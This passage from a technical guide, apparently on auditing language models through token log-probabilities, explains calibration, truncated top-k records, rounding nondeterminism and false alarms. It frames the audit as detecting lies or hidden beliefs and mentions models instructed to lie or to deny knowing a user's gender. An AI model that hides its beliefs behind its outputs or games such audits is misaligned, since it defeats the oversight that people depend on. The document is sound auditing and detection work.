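In the painkiller example, the claim that the drug is safe with alcohol had a probability of 0.28. An auditor could take this to mean that the model assigns the claim a 28% chance of being true. It could also mean only that the claim would appear in 28% of the texts the model might write at this point, which may have little to do with whether it is true. Researchers disagree about which reading is right, and the answer seems to depend on the model's training and on where in the text the number comes from.

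### One coin, three distributions

In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2026) argue against treating token probabilities as estimates about the world. Their main example is a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. If a model has to complete a sentence about a toss, the ideal probability for the word "heads" depends on the task.

Suppose a model is completing a sentence about the toss of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. If the task is to continue text as people would write it, the probability of "heads" should match how often people write "heads" in such sentences, which might be 80% regardless of the coin's bias. If the task is to guess an unseen toss, the model should always output "heads". It will then be right 70% of the time, whereas a model that outputs "heads" 70% of the time and "tails" 30% will be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If the task is to state the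 probability of heads, the model should output "70%" with probability close to 1.

A model with a perfect estimate of the coin's odds could therefore produce a record that shows "tails" at a probability of 0.2 or 0, or one that includes neither "heads" nor "tails".

Pretraining, which teaches a model to predict text, pushes it towards the first distribution. Reinforcement learning pushes it towards the second, because it rewards single outputs and a model gets the most reward by always giving the best one. Developers usually add a penalty that limits how far this training changes the model. Many studies have found that chat models' token probabilities are higher than their accuracy justifies. Wagner and Abend call this reading a "category error", since a model trained to give the best answer need not give its second choice a probability that matches its uncertainty.

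The text distribution can mislead in the other direction too. Models tend to describe bananas as green, probably because writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow. Wagner and Abend also cite a 2022 survey in which about 10% of American adults said that the Earth is flat. A model that reproduced these opinions would give "flat" a probability of about 0.10. An auditor using a 5% threshold would flag that answer, but its probability would be evidence only of what people say.

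### What calibration shows

The main reply to this argument comes from research on calibration. A model is calibrated if a fraction *p* of the answers to which it gives probability *p* are correct. Suppose it gives probability 0.9 to its answers to 100 questions and 0.6 to its answers to another 100. If it is perfectly calibrated, 90 answers in the first group and 60 in the second are correct. If only 70 in the first group are correct, and still 60 in the second, the gaps between probability and accuracy are 0.2 and 0. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group, so here it is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

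Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so it can't show whether a particular answer is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help identify which answers are wrong.

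Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether calibration holds for the meaning of an answer as well as for single tokens. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers meant Paris, the confidence was 0.7. They ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using maths problems and factual questions. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with a billion parameters or fewer.

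One proposed explanation for why a model's answer probabilities can match its accuracy is that pretraining tends to find improvements that are easy to learn. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.7 on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of that answer would improve the model's predictions of the training text. This change is easy to learn only if the model can already predict the distribution of its answers before writing anything.

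This explanation can be reconciled with Wagner and Abend's argument. Most written answers to trivia questions are correct, so a good prediction of the text is also a good estimate of the truth. It is a worse estimate where writers are often wrong or leave out the obvious, as with the flat Earth and the bananas. An auditor therefore has more reason to trust a base model's probabilities on a capital city than on a popular misconception.

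The experiments also check only the top answer, while an auditor most needs to know whether the probabilities of the lower-ranked answers are accurate. If a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, the runner-up might be right in most of the remaining cases or in hardly any. An auditor can test this on questions with known answers by collecting every runner-up with a probability between, say, 0.2 and 0.4 and counting how many were correct.

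### How post-training changes it

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer, had worsened the model's calibration. Most later reports don't cover calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the documents for nine newer models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any.

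Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the damage in six open models on the multiple-choice test MMLU. They ran each instruction-tuned version twice, once with a plain prompt and once in the chat format that users normally get. These are the expected calibration errors:

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
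|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Most of the damage came from the tuning, and the chat format added a little more. The models' average accuracy rose from 68% to 73% over the same steps. The small Gemma model got 58% of the questions right in the chat format, so an error of 0.42 is what it would score if it gave every answer a probability of nearly 1. A record from such a model has almost no alternatives to flag, right or wrong. (The paper describes these errors as covering all four options, but the Gemma figures are too high for that and seem to cover only the top answer.)

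The type of training affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and the one fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than the one that also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast on a set of common-sense questions. Qwen3-8B started with an accuracy of 81% and a calibration error of 0.17. Fine-tuning on the correct answers barely changed the accuracy but cut the error to 0.06. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 84% but only reduced the error to 0.15. Some of this difference may come from how the models answered, since the fine-tuned model answered immediately and the other reasoned first.

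Post-training also often concentrates the recorded probabilities on fewer tokens. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that the first token's probabilities became more concentrated with each stage of post-training. In the last stage, a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. According to *Sparse but Critical* (2026), this kind of training substantially changes the probabilities at only a few positions, where it mostly moves probability among tokens that were already candidates. An alternative token that is unlikely in the final model may therefore have been likely earlier in training.

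Wagner and Abend would rather have the model state its probabilities in words, though they accept that current models often do this badly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found large errors when they asked models for the percentage chance that each of a question's four options was correct, presenting the options one at a time. Only one option in four is right, so a model that claimed 96% for every option would have a calibration error of 0.71. The small Gemma model's error was also 0.71, and the other tuned models in the chat format had errors between 0.41 and 0.68. Wagner and Abend can reply that better training would fix this, but that training for best answers will never make token probabilities express doubt. For now, an auditor can't assume that a stated percentage is more reliable than the recorded token probabilities.

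### Comparing answers to the same question

An auditor usually compares two answers to the same question, which is harder than comparing answers to different questions. Zenn and Geiping studied both kinds of comparison in *When are likely answers right?* (ICML, 2026). They used Qwen and Olmo models of up to 8 billion parameters, eight ways of choosing tokens, and six benchmarks in subjects such as maths, medicine and coding. They compared the probability of each full response with whether its answer was correct.

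Across the questions in a benchmark, more probable responses were usually correct more often. This correlation was strongest in maths. It was mostly positive in post-trained models, but in base models it was negative on a test of following instructions. Among 32 responses to the same question, sampled at a temperature of 0.25, the correlation largely disappeared. The correlations for individual questions were spread evenly around zero, and only the maths benchmark had a positive average. They tended to be higher on questions the model usually got right.

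This result is about the probability of one exact text. As in the cathedral example, the most probable wording can belong to the less probable claim. In Zenn and Geiping's voting experiment, choosing the most common answer among the samples generally worked better than giving more weight to the more probable responses. Counting answers estimates the total probability of each claim, the quantity that Nakkiran and colleagues found to be calibrated in base models. Both findings are further reasons to compare the total probabilities of whole claims.

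Even these totals can conflict with the same model's answer to a direct question. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) posed problems about dice, coins and medical statistics both as multiple-choice questions about a probability and as texts that stopped just before the outcome. For the texts, they read the probabilities of the possible next words. The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 covers ten open models and about 1,300 scenarios.

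In one case, Llama-3.3-70B received figures on the mental health of hospital workers, 18% of whom worked in surgical wards. Burnout affected 8% of surgical staff and 16% of the others, while anxiety affected 13% of surgical staff and 10% of the others. For a worker named Sam, whose ward is unknown, the chance of burnout is 0.18 × 8% + 0.82 × 16% = 14.56%, and the chance of anxiety, calculated the same way, is 10.54%. When asked for the chance of anxiety, the model gave the correct option a probability of 99.96%. But when it had to complete "Sam is most likely to suffer from", it gave "anxiety" a probability of 99.08%. It then wrote out the sums, got both results right, and still concluded that anxiety was more likely.

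The two tasks aren't quite equivalent, because the first requires one rate and the second requires comparing three. Wagner and Abend's argument explains why nearly all the probability went to one diagnosis, since the sentence requires a best guess, but not why the guess was wrong. "Burnout" had a probability below 1% at the position where the model named the diagnosis, so no reasonable audit threshold would have flagged it, even though the model calculated the correct figure a few lines later.

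The probabilities also depended on details that should not matter. When a text offered options A and B and said they were equally likely, the ten models gave A a probability between 0.72 and 0.99. In some other scenarios, reversing the order of the options reversed the preference. An auditor can easily test the reversed order before interpreting the probability of any option in a list.

### The same words under another prompt

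The probability a model assigns to a text depends on the prompt that precedes it. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had the base version of Llama-3.1-8B write 1,089 short poems about animals, then used teacher forcing to score the same tokens after other prompts. Each token's probability changed by an average of 0.010 after a reworded request to write the poem and 0.034 after a request to rate it.

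Some of that difference came from the wording, because the two requests to write were nearly identical. With four varied requests to write and three to judge, switching between the two tasks changed the probabilities about 1.8 times as much as rewording a request to write. The ratio was between 1.5 and 2.1 in all five models tested. The changes were small, and they were largest near the beginning of the poem. In Llama, the correlation between the two sets of probabilities was about 0.97 or 0.98.

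The study covered only poems, which are neither true nor false, so it can't show a change of belief. But it shows that the probabilities depend partly on whether the prompt asks the model to write or to judge. An auditor who scores a finished answer under a prompt such as "Check this answer" will get somewhat different probabilities from those recorded when the model wrote it. The difference is likely to be largest at the opening, where many factual answers are decided.

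### When the first token is not the answer

Wang and colleagues showed in 2024 that the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models often don't match the answers in the full text. Many multiple-choice tests read a model's answer from the first token of its reply, which is unreliable because chat models often open with "Sure" or "Certainly".

Suppose the first token is "Sure" with probability 0.90, A with 0.06, B with 0.03 and C with 0.01. An auditor who keeps only the letters and renormalises gets 0.60 for A and 0.30 for B, but these figures cover only the 10% of replies that start with a letter. If "Sure" always leads to "Sure, the answer is", and B then has a probability of 0.80, the model will answer B at least 72% of the time.

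Formatting can have the same effect. In the medical scenarios, Mistral-Small-24B put an average of 25% of its probability on tokens other than the listed diagnoses, because it tended to start with the asterisks used for bold type. Mondal and colleagues reported this share for every model and scenario, and auditors should do the same.

One remedy is to start the reply with "Answer:", as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did, so that a letter comes next. This makes the probabilities easy to read, but the model might never have begun its own reply that way. To audit a reply that a user received, it is better to read the probabilities at the commitment step in that reply.

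### When the reasoning has already settled the answer

A model that reasons before it answers may make its decision before the visible answer begins. Yaldiz and colleagues describe the final token in such models as an extraction step, which copies the decision already reached in the reasoning. Its probability is usually close to 1 whether the decision is right or wrong. The researchers sampled 64 responses to each question to look for reasoning that led to better-calibrated final tokens, and concluded that the models produced no such reasoning for reinforcement learning to encourage.

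The probability of an answer *a* to a question *x* is an average over all the reasoning *r* that the model might write:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose the model's reasoning concludes that the painkiller is unsafe with alcohol 70% of the time and safe 30% of the time, and the final token matches that conclusion with a probability of 0.99. The overall probability of "safe" is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99, or about 0.30. But the record for any single response shows 0.99 for the chosen answer and 0.01 for the other. The strong alternative appeared at an earlier position, perhaps where the model recalled how the drug affects the liver.

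To find where the answer was still undecided, the auditor has to sample alternative continuations from points within the reasoning or repeat the whole response many times. Many commercial products hide the reasoning or show only a summary, so an outsider may see only the text produced after the answer was settled. The same problem arose with the false statements GPT-OSS produced when instructed to lie.

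Sampling the response repeatedly doesn't guarantee a calibrated probability. Nakkiran and colleagues tested base models that reasoned through primary-school maths problems. The most common final answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the samples. An auditor who treated the share of other answers as the chance of error would have overestimated that chance. On harder maths, instruction-tuned models that reasoned were overconfident. The model can't easily predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning, so the mechanism that calibrates short answers doesn't apply.

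### What an auditor can claim

For the painkiller, the auditor can write that, given this prompt, the model had about a 28% chance of telling the user the drug is safe with alcohol. The record and the sampled continuations are enough to support this claim about what the model could easily have written. The 28% figure assumes sampling from the raw distribution, so the auditor should also report the chance under the settings users get. A company that runs a medical chatbot has reason to act on that number whether or not the model believes anything.

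The claim that the model is unsure about the drug needs more evidence. The auditor should reword the question, reverse the order of any options, and ask about a specific patient who has taken the pill with wine. If "safe" has a probability of 0.28 when the question is "Is it safe?" but falls to almost zero when the question is "Is it dangerous?", the wording probably produced the 0.28. If the probability stays near 0.28 in every version, the auditor can check how often the model's second-ranked answers are correct at that probability on other drug questions with known answers. A rate close to 28% would be good evidence that the number reflects uncertainty about the facts.

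An auditor would need even stronger evidence to conclude that the model believes the alternative and wrote the opposite, because uncertainty alone would produce the same record. The auditor would have to show that the alternative guides the model's behavior elsewhere, as when models trained to deny knowing a user's gender still chose the feminine form in a French translation. In the painkiller example, the model could say that combining the drug with alcohol is unsafe when asked, but repeatedly leave alcohol off the list of things to avoid when it writes instructions for patients.

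## Errors in the recorded numbers

An auditor can interpret token probabilities correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion because the recorded numbers are incomplete or inaccurate. The auditor can calculate an exact limit on some of these errors from the record, but can detect others only by repeating the measurement.

### What a short list leaves out

Most services that return probabilities return only a few per position. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) requested probabilities from many hosted models. Two providers returned them for 5 tokens per position, one for 8, and the rest for 20.

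The auditor can still calculate the missing mass, which is the total probability of the unlisted tokens, by subtracting the sum of the listed probabilities from 1. No unlisted token can be more probable than the last token on the list. These two facts limit how large the auditor's error can be. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) uses them to work out how closely an outsider could copy a model.

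A token in 21st place can't have a probability above 1/21, or 0.048, because 20 other tokens are at least as probable. A list of 20 therefore always includes every token that reaches a 5% threshold. A list of five can omit a token with a probability of up to 1/6, or 0.167. (In vLLM's records, the last entry may be an emitted token that ranked far below the others. The limit comes from the last of the top tokens, not from that extra entry.)

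The limits on concept mass, the summed probability of the tokens that begin one answer, follow directly. Let *M* be the listed part of that sum, *r* the missing mass, *c* the smallest probability among the top tokens, and *h* the number of unlisted tokens that could begin the answer. Then

$$M \le P_{\text{mass}} \le M + \min(r,\,hc)$$

In the cathedral example, suppose the list had stopped after Mos (0.312), Saint (0.244), C (0.131) and St (0.115). The missing mass would be 0.198. The right answer's concept mass would be at least 0.490, so the auditor would know it exceeded the probability of Mos. But the wrong answers could have as much as 0.312 + 0.198 = 0.510, so the auditor couldn't tell whether the right answer had more than half of the probability.

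Entropy also has a lower and an upper limit. The unlisted tokens contribute −*r* log₂ *r* plus *r* times the entropy of the unlisted part taken by itself. That last entropy is smallest, at zero, if one token holds all the missing mass, and largest if all *V* − *K* unlisted tokens share it equally, where *V* is the vocabulary size and *K* the length of the list. So

$$H_{\text{low}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i - r\log_2 r$$

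$$H_{\text{low}} \le H \le H_{\text{low}} + r\log_2(V-K)$$

Suppose a record lists five tokens with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, leaving 0.05 unrecorded. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the entropy is between 1.98 and 2.81 bits. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025), which looks for errors in scanned text, uses the lower limit as its estimate. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) gets a tighter upper limit, 2.25 bits in this example, by assuming that only the top 50 tokens can be sampled. That limit applies to the processed distribution. An auditor of the raw distribution has to allow for the whole vocabulary.

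Another common method ignores the missing mass and renormalises the list. In the example this gives 1.78 bits, which is below the lower limit. *AdaKP* (2026) sets out the same breakdown of the entropy, which implies that renormalising never overstates the entropy if the missing mass is at most 1/*K*.

The missing mass is often small. According to *HALT* (2026), the top 20 tokens hold 95% to 99.7% of the probability across 12 models. *Beyond Parallel Blindness* (2026) reports an average missing mass of 0.0002 at 120 positions from a commercial model. These averages hide differences between types of text. In *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, Sneiderman (2026) tested four models on his own server and cut their token lists to different lengths. For multiple-choice questions, the calibration error was the same with 5 tokens as with 99,000. In open-ended text, more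 than 1% of the probability was missing from a 20-token list at about one position in five.

### Filling in or leaving out

When an answer isn't on the list of recorded probabilities, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives it a probability of zero, while Chauvin and colleagues give it the smallest value on the list. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the two methods on lists of 20 and finds that the choice changes its final scores by less than 0.004.

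For a single missing one-token answer, these two values are the ends of the possible range. When several answers are missing, they may not all be able to have the larger value. In the list of five above, three missing answers at 0.04 each would total 0.12, but only 0.05 of the probability is missing.

A stricter approach is to exclude incomplete cases. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) studied whether a pre-filled number changes a model's choice. In one game, seven models each chose to take between 0 and 30 units from a shared resource. The researchers read each model's choices from its top five tokens. If the valid answers among those five had a combined probability below 0.90, the researchers excluded the case from every analysis that needed the full distribution. They never filled in missing values.

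The 0.90 coverage threshold was high enough for their question. In this game, a neutrally worded default raised the probability of the pre-filled number by 0.53 on average, so a missing 0.10 could rarely reverse the result. A search for contradictions needs higher coverage, because if five recorded tokens have a probability of 0.18 each, coverage is exactly 0.90, but a sixth token could have the remaining 0.10, which is twice the 5% threshold.

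Excluding cases with low coverage also removes those in which the model is most uncertain. If a model spread its probability evenly over all 31 numbers, the top five would cover only 16% of it. An auditor interested in uncertainty should keep such cases and report the upper and lower limits. It also helps to check why coverage is low, because a longer list includes valid answers ranked further down but doesn't help when the model is likely to begin with "Sure" rather than a number.

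### Answers that take several tokens

Some models write 23 as one token and others as "2" followed by "3". In the second kind of model, "2" is also the first token of 20 and of 2 itself. Montero-Porras and colleagues rebuild the answers by multiplying probabilities from two positions. Suppose "2" has a probability of 0.60 at the first position:

| Answer | First token | What follows "2" | Probability of the answer |
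|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.60 | "3", 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.60 | "0", 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.60 | end of answer, 0.15 | 0.09 |

The remaining 0.03 is the probability of other continuations. An auditor who treated the first token as the whole answer would report a probability of 0.60 for the answer 2, nearly seven times the correct figure. Montero-Porras and colleagues therefore count a single digit as the answer only if the next token ends the text.

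If the model wrote 18, its record has no probabilities for what would have followed "2". To get them, the auditor has to run the model again with an answer that starts with "2", which some providers don't allow. Montero-Porras and colleagues had to drop an eighth model because its provider restricted fixing the start of an answer.

The number of runs grows quickly with the length of the answer. With ten digits to try at each position, a two-digit answer needs up to 10 extra runs and a three-digit answer up to 110. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting word ratings from models, therefore uses logprobs only for whole numbers from 0 to 999 and advises against them for decimals. The probability missing from the list also grows with answer length. If the list covers 95% of the probability at each position, it covers about 90% for two-token answers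 and 86% for three-token answers.

Names cause the same problem when an auditor compares two models. Suppose one model has a single token for "Paris" and gives it 0.70. The other gives 0.80 to "Par", then 0.85 to "is" and 0.14 to "ma", for Parma. The second model's first-token probability is higher, but its probability for Paris is 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68, slightly lower than the first model's. The division into tokens can also change during an audit. Chauvin and colleagues saw the tokens in one service's record change while their probabilities stayed the same, which they attribute to a small change in the tokenizer, the code that splits text into tokens. Storing each token's identification number along with its text is safer.

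The formula for combining the token probabilities can matter more than the length of the list. Sneiderman compared five ways to turn the logprobs of a multi-token answer into one confidence score: the product, two kinds of average, the lowest value and the first token alone. The choice changed the calibration error by 0.15 to 0.29, depending on the model. For the answer 23, with token probabilities of 0.60 and 0.50, the product gives the correct probability, 0.30. The lowest value gives 0.50, both averages give about 0.55, and the first token alone gives 0.60.

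### Why the same prompt gives different numbers

Two identical requests can return different logprobs, even at temperature zero, because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. On most computers, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to change the rounded sum. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

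Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why the order of addition varies. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects how the software divides the sums among the parts of the chip. The same request can therefore get slightly different logits at busy and quiet times. Thinking Machines sent a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City.

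The number format determines how large these changes are. FP32 uses 32 bits per number. FP16 and BF16 both use 16, but BF16 spends more of them on the range of sizes it can store and has fewer left for precision. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small Qwen model on the same texts alone and in a batch of 32. They measured how much the gap between the two highest logits changed at 32,640 positions:

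| Format | Typical change in the gap | Change exceeded at 1 position in 1,000 | Times the top two tokens swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.00001 | 0.00006 | 0 |
| FP16 | 0.011 | 0.047 | 45 |
| BF16 | 0.084 | 0.375 | 320 |

They also ran each text alone a second time, which produced no swaps, so the batch was responsible for all of them.

An auditor can use these figures to judge whether rounding could have reversed the order of two tokens. The gap between their logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The order reverses only if the change from rounding is larger than this gap. In the painkiller example, the gap between No and Yes is 0.5, which is larger than even the rare changes in BF16. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.42 and 0.40 have a gap of 0.049, so they could easily swap in BF16 but would rarely swap in FP16. The figures come from one model with half a billion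 parameters, so an auditor should repeat the measurement on the model under audit.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show two greedy runs in BF16 in which the most likely token changed from "know" to "have". In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The gap between the two tokens' logits was 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, the two records differed by a single rounding step.

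Such swaps are common over a long answer. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths problems in 12 set-ups that varied the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. In BF16, the answers diverged at some point on more than 90% of the problems, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

The effect on a token's probability depends on how large that probability is. If a token's logit moves by a small amount δ while the others stay the same, its probability *p* changes by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ. With δ at 0.1, a probability of 0.5 changes by about 0.025, while one of 0.01 or 0.99 changes by only about 0.001. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) report measurements that fit this pattern. They ran four models in BF16 50 times per prompt and compared the probabilities of the ten most probable tokens at each position. For about 90% of these tokens,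 the highest and lowest probabilities differed by less than 0.01%. For about 1%, the difference reached 5%. The large differences were at probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, the range an auditor is most likely to investigate.

By the same formula, a token probability of 0.05 changes by about 0.005 when the token's logit moves by 0.1. With a fixed threshold of 0.05, an alternative with a probability between 0.045 and 0.055 may therefore pass in one run and fail in the next.

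### Comparing the record with a second run

Auditors who use teacher forcing to record probabilities afterwards face larger differences, because they often run different software from the server that generated the answer. In a thread on vLLM's forum, *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs*, a user generated text in vLLM from two prompts, then scored the same tokens in Hugging Face's Transformers, another widely used program for running models. Both runs used the same weights, number format and temperature. The probabilities differed by 0.006 on average and by 0.089 at most. One token had a probability of 0.51 in vLLM and 0.55 in Transformers. The participants suspected the matrix calculations but didn't confirm the cause.

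A different number format can change the text itself. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models in BF16 and FP16 on the same hardware. Between 49% and 100% of the greedy answers differed, depending on the model and task. When they examined a 1-billion-parameter model closely, they found that 30 of the 59 answers that diverged did so at an exact tie in BF16. They point out that an auditor whose copy of the model uses another format may be unable to reproduce the logged text.

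If a token emitted under greedy decoding ranks second in the replay, that is weak evidence of interference when the top two tokens are nearly tied, because rounding can swap their order. Rounding is an unlikely explanation if the gap between them is several times larger than the change it usually causes in that number format.

### Reducing the variation

Someone who runs the model can remove most of the variation. One way is to run the whole model in FP32, which takes about twice the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast method stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32 bits. It kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32. Thinking Machines instead rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affects the order of the sums. All 1,000 Feynman answers were then identical, but a speed test took 42 seconds instead of 26.

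An outsider can repeat the request and average the results, as Chauvin and colleagues do. They sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that each token's logprob fluctuated around a stable average. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), which concerns AI cheating in exercises, gives a lower limit for such an average. Its authors assume only that the requests are independent and that the service doesn't change. With *K* requests, an average of *p̂*, and a chance η that the limit is wrong, the true average is at least

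$$\hat{p} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{2K}}$$

With 30 requests, an average of 0.28 and η at 0.05, the limit is only 0.06. It is this low because the formula allows each reading to be anywhere from 0 to 1. But if the 30 readings have a standard deviation of 0.02, the standard error of their average is about 0.004.

Both calculations require independent readings, and thirty requests sent within one minute may not be independent, because the software adds the numbers in the same order whenever the batch size is the same. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got exactly the same statistics from batches of 16, 32 and 64. With 512 tokens, their model's gaps didn't change at any batch size they tried, but with 256 tokens more than half of them did. An auditor who runs only one test could therefore wrongly conclude that a server is perfectly stable. It is better to spread the requests over several hours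 and to test texts of the length that the audit will use.

### Missing and placeholder values

Sometimes the record has no numbers. A user on OpenAI's forum reported that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 returned logprobs for ordinary text but an empty list when the request required output in a fixed JSON format, while GPT-4.1 returned logprobs in both cases. An auditor who counted suspicious alternatives would find none in the empty lists and could mistake the missing data for a clean result.

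Another user in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* claimed that OpenAI calculates the returned logprobs separately, in a way that hides special tokens and the probabilities of tokens sampled from below the top 20. Nothing in the thread confirms this. If it were true, the auditor could no longer separate the answers 2 and 20 using the probability of the token that ends the answer. The total probability missing from the returned list at that position would give only an upper limit on that token's probability.

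Placeholders are harder to notice than gaps because they look like data. If the software writes −9999 when it has no logprob, one such value in a 100-token answer lowers the average logprob by about 100. It also converts to a probability of zero, although the real probability might be 0.03. The user who compared vLLM with Transformers also complained that values which should have been within range were frequently minus infinity. Top-k or top-p truncation also produces minus infinity, so the auditor needs the sampling settings to interpret it.

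Summing the listed probabilities at each position is a quick way to find errors. If the sum exceeds 1 by more than rounding error, the values aren't probabilities. Sneiderman found that some services return raw logits labelled as logprobs. If the sum is exactly 1 at every position, even where many continuations are plausible, the service may have renormalised over the tokens it displays. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) also allows for this possibility. Renormalising makes the missing mass look like zero, and none of the limits above apply. The auditor should store empty values and placeholders as missing, never as zero, and report how many positions they affect.

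### False alarms

Accurate numbers still produce false alarms, because most likely alternatives are harmless. Suppose an audit flags 60 positions, and 3 of them contain an alternative that really contradicts the text. A judge, either a person or another model, then examines all 60. It catches 90% of the true contradictions and wrongly reports 5% of the others:

| | Positions | Share reported | Expected reports |
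|---|---|---|---|
| True contradictions | 3 | 90% | 2.70 |
| Harmless alternatives | 57 | 5% | 2.85 |
| Total | 60 | | 5.55 |

The judge classifies 95% of the positions correctly, but about 51% of its reports are wrong because harmless alternatives outnumber contradictions 19 to 1. The detector for rare lies has the same problem. If the judge wrongly reported 20% of the harmless alternatives, 81% of its reports would be wrong.

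A higher probability threshold helps if it removes more harmless alternatives than contradictions. If raising it from 5% to 10% leaves 20 positions, 2 of them true contradictions, the judge would make on average 1.8 correct reports and 0.9 wrong ones, so only a third of its reports would be wrong. But the higher threshold would also have removed one of the three contradictions before it reached the judge.

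Repeating the judgement can help much more if the errors are independent. If the auditor accepts only positions that the judge reports twice, the expected result is 3 × 0.9² = 2.43 correct reports and 57 × 0.05² = 0.14 wrong ones, so about 6% of the reports are wrong. But a judge that misreads a sentence once will probably misread it again. If half of the wrong reports from the first judgement recur, 1.43 remain, and 37% of the reports are wrong. The second judgement should therefore use new evidence, such as fresh continuations or a reworded question. Recording the same probabilities again removes only the alternatives that passed the threshold because of rounding.

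The auditor can estimate the judge's error rate by running the same procedure on a control set of honest, correct answers that resemble the audited ones in topic, length and format. People then check the results. If the judge wrongly reports 10 of 200 harmless alternatives, its estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.4% to 9%. At those rates, the judge would wrongly report 1.4 to 5.1 of the audit's 57 harmless positions on average, so about a third to two thirds of its reports could be wrong. A larger control set would narrow the range.

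An auditor can also use honest answers to measure how often real contradictions appear when nothing is wrong. If a tenth of them contain a contradicting alternative with a probability of 0.28, finding one that probable in a suspect answer is weak evidence of a lie. Chauvin and colleagues face a similar problem in detecting changes to hosted models, and they report a change only if their measure is both large in absolute terms and far above its usual level for that service. An auditor could likewise require an alternative to have a probability of at least 0.1 and to be more probable than those in 95% of the honest answers.

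## Who can obtain the record, and how a provider can alter it

An auditor needs the recorded probabilities, but the companies that sell the most capable models often don't return them. A company that does return them controls every step between the model and the numbers, so an outsider needs a way to check that the probabilities come from the advertised model, running as advertised.

### What the providers return

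OpenAI's rule depends on reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide to the GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models, tells developers to remove every request for logprobs unless the effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra don't, so outsiders get no probabilities from the two strongest models in the guide. The reference page *GPT-6 Astra* lists "low" as that model's lowest effort. According to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI hasn't returned logprobs for any reasoning model since the first one, o1-preview.

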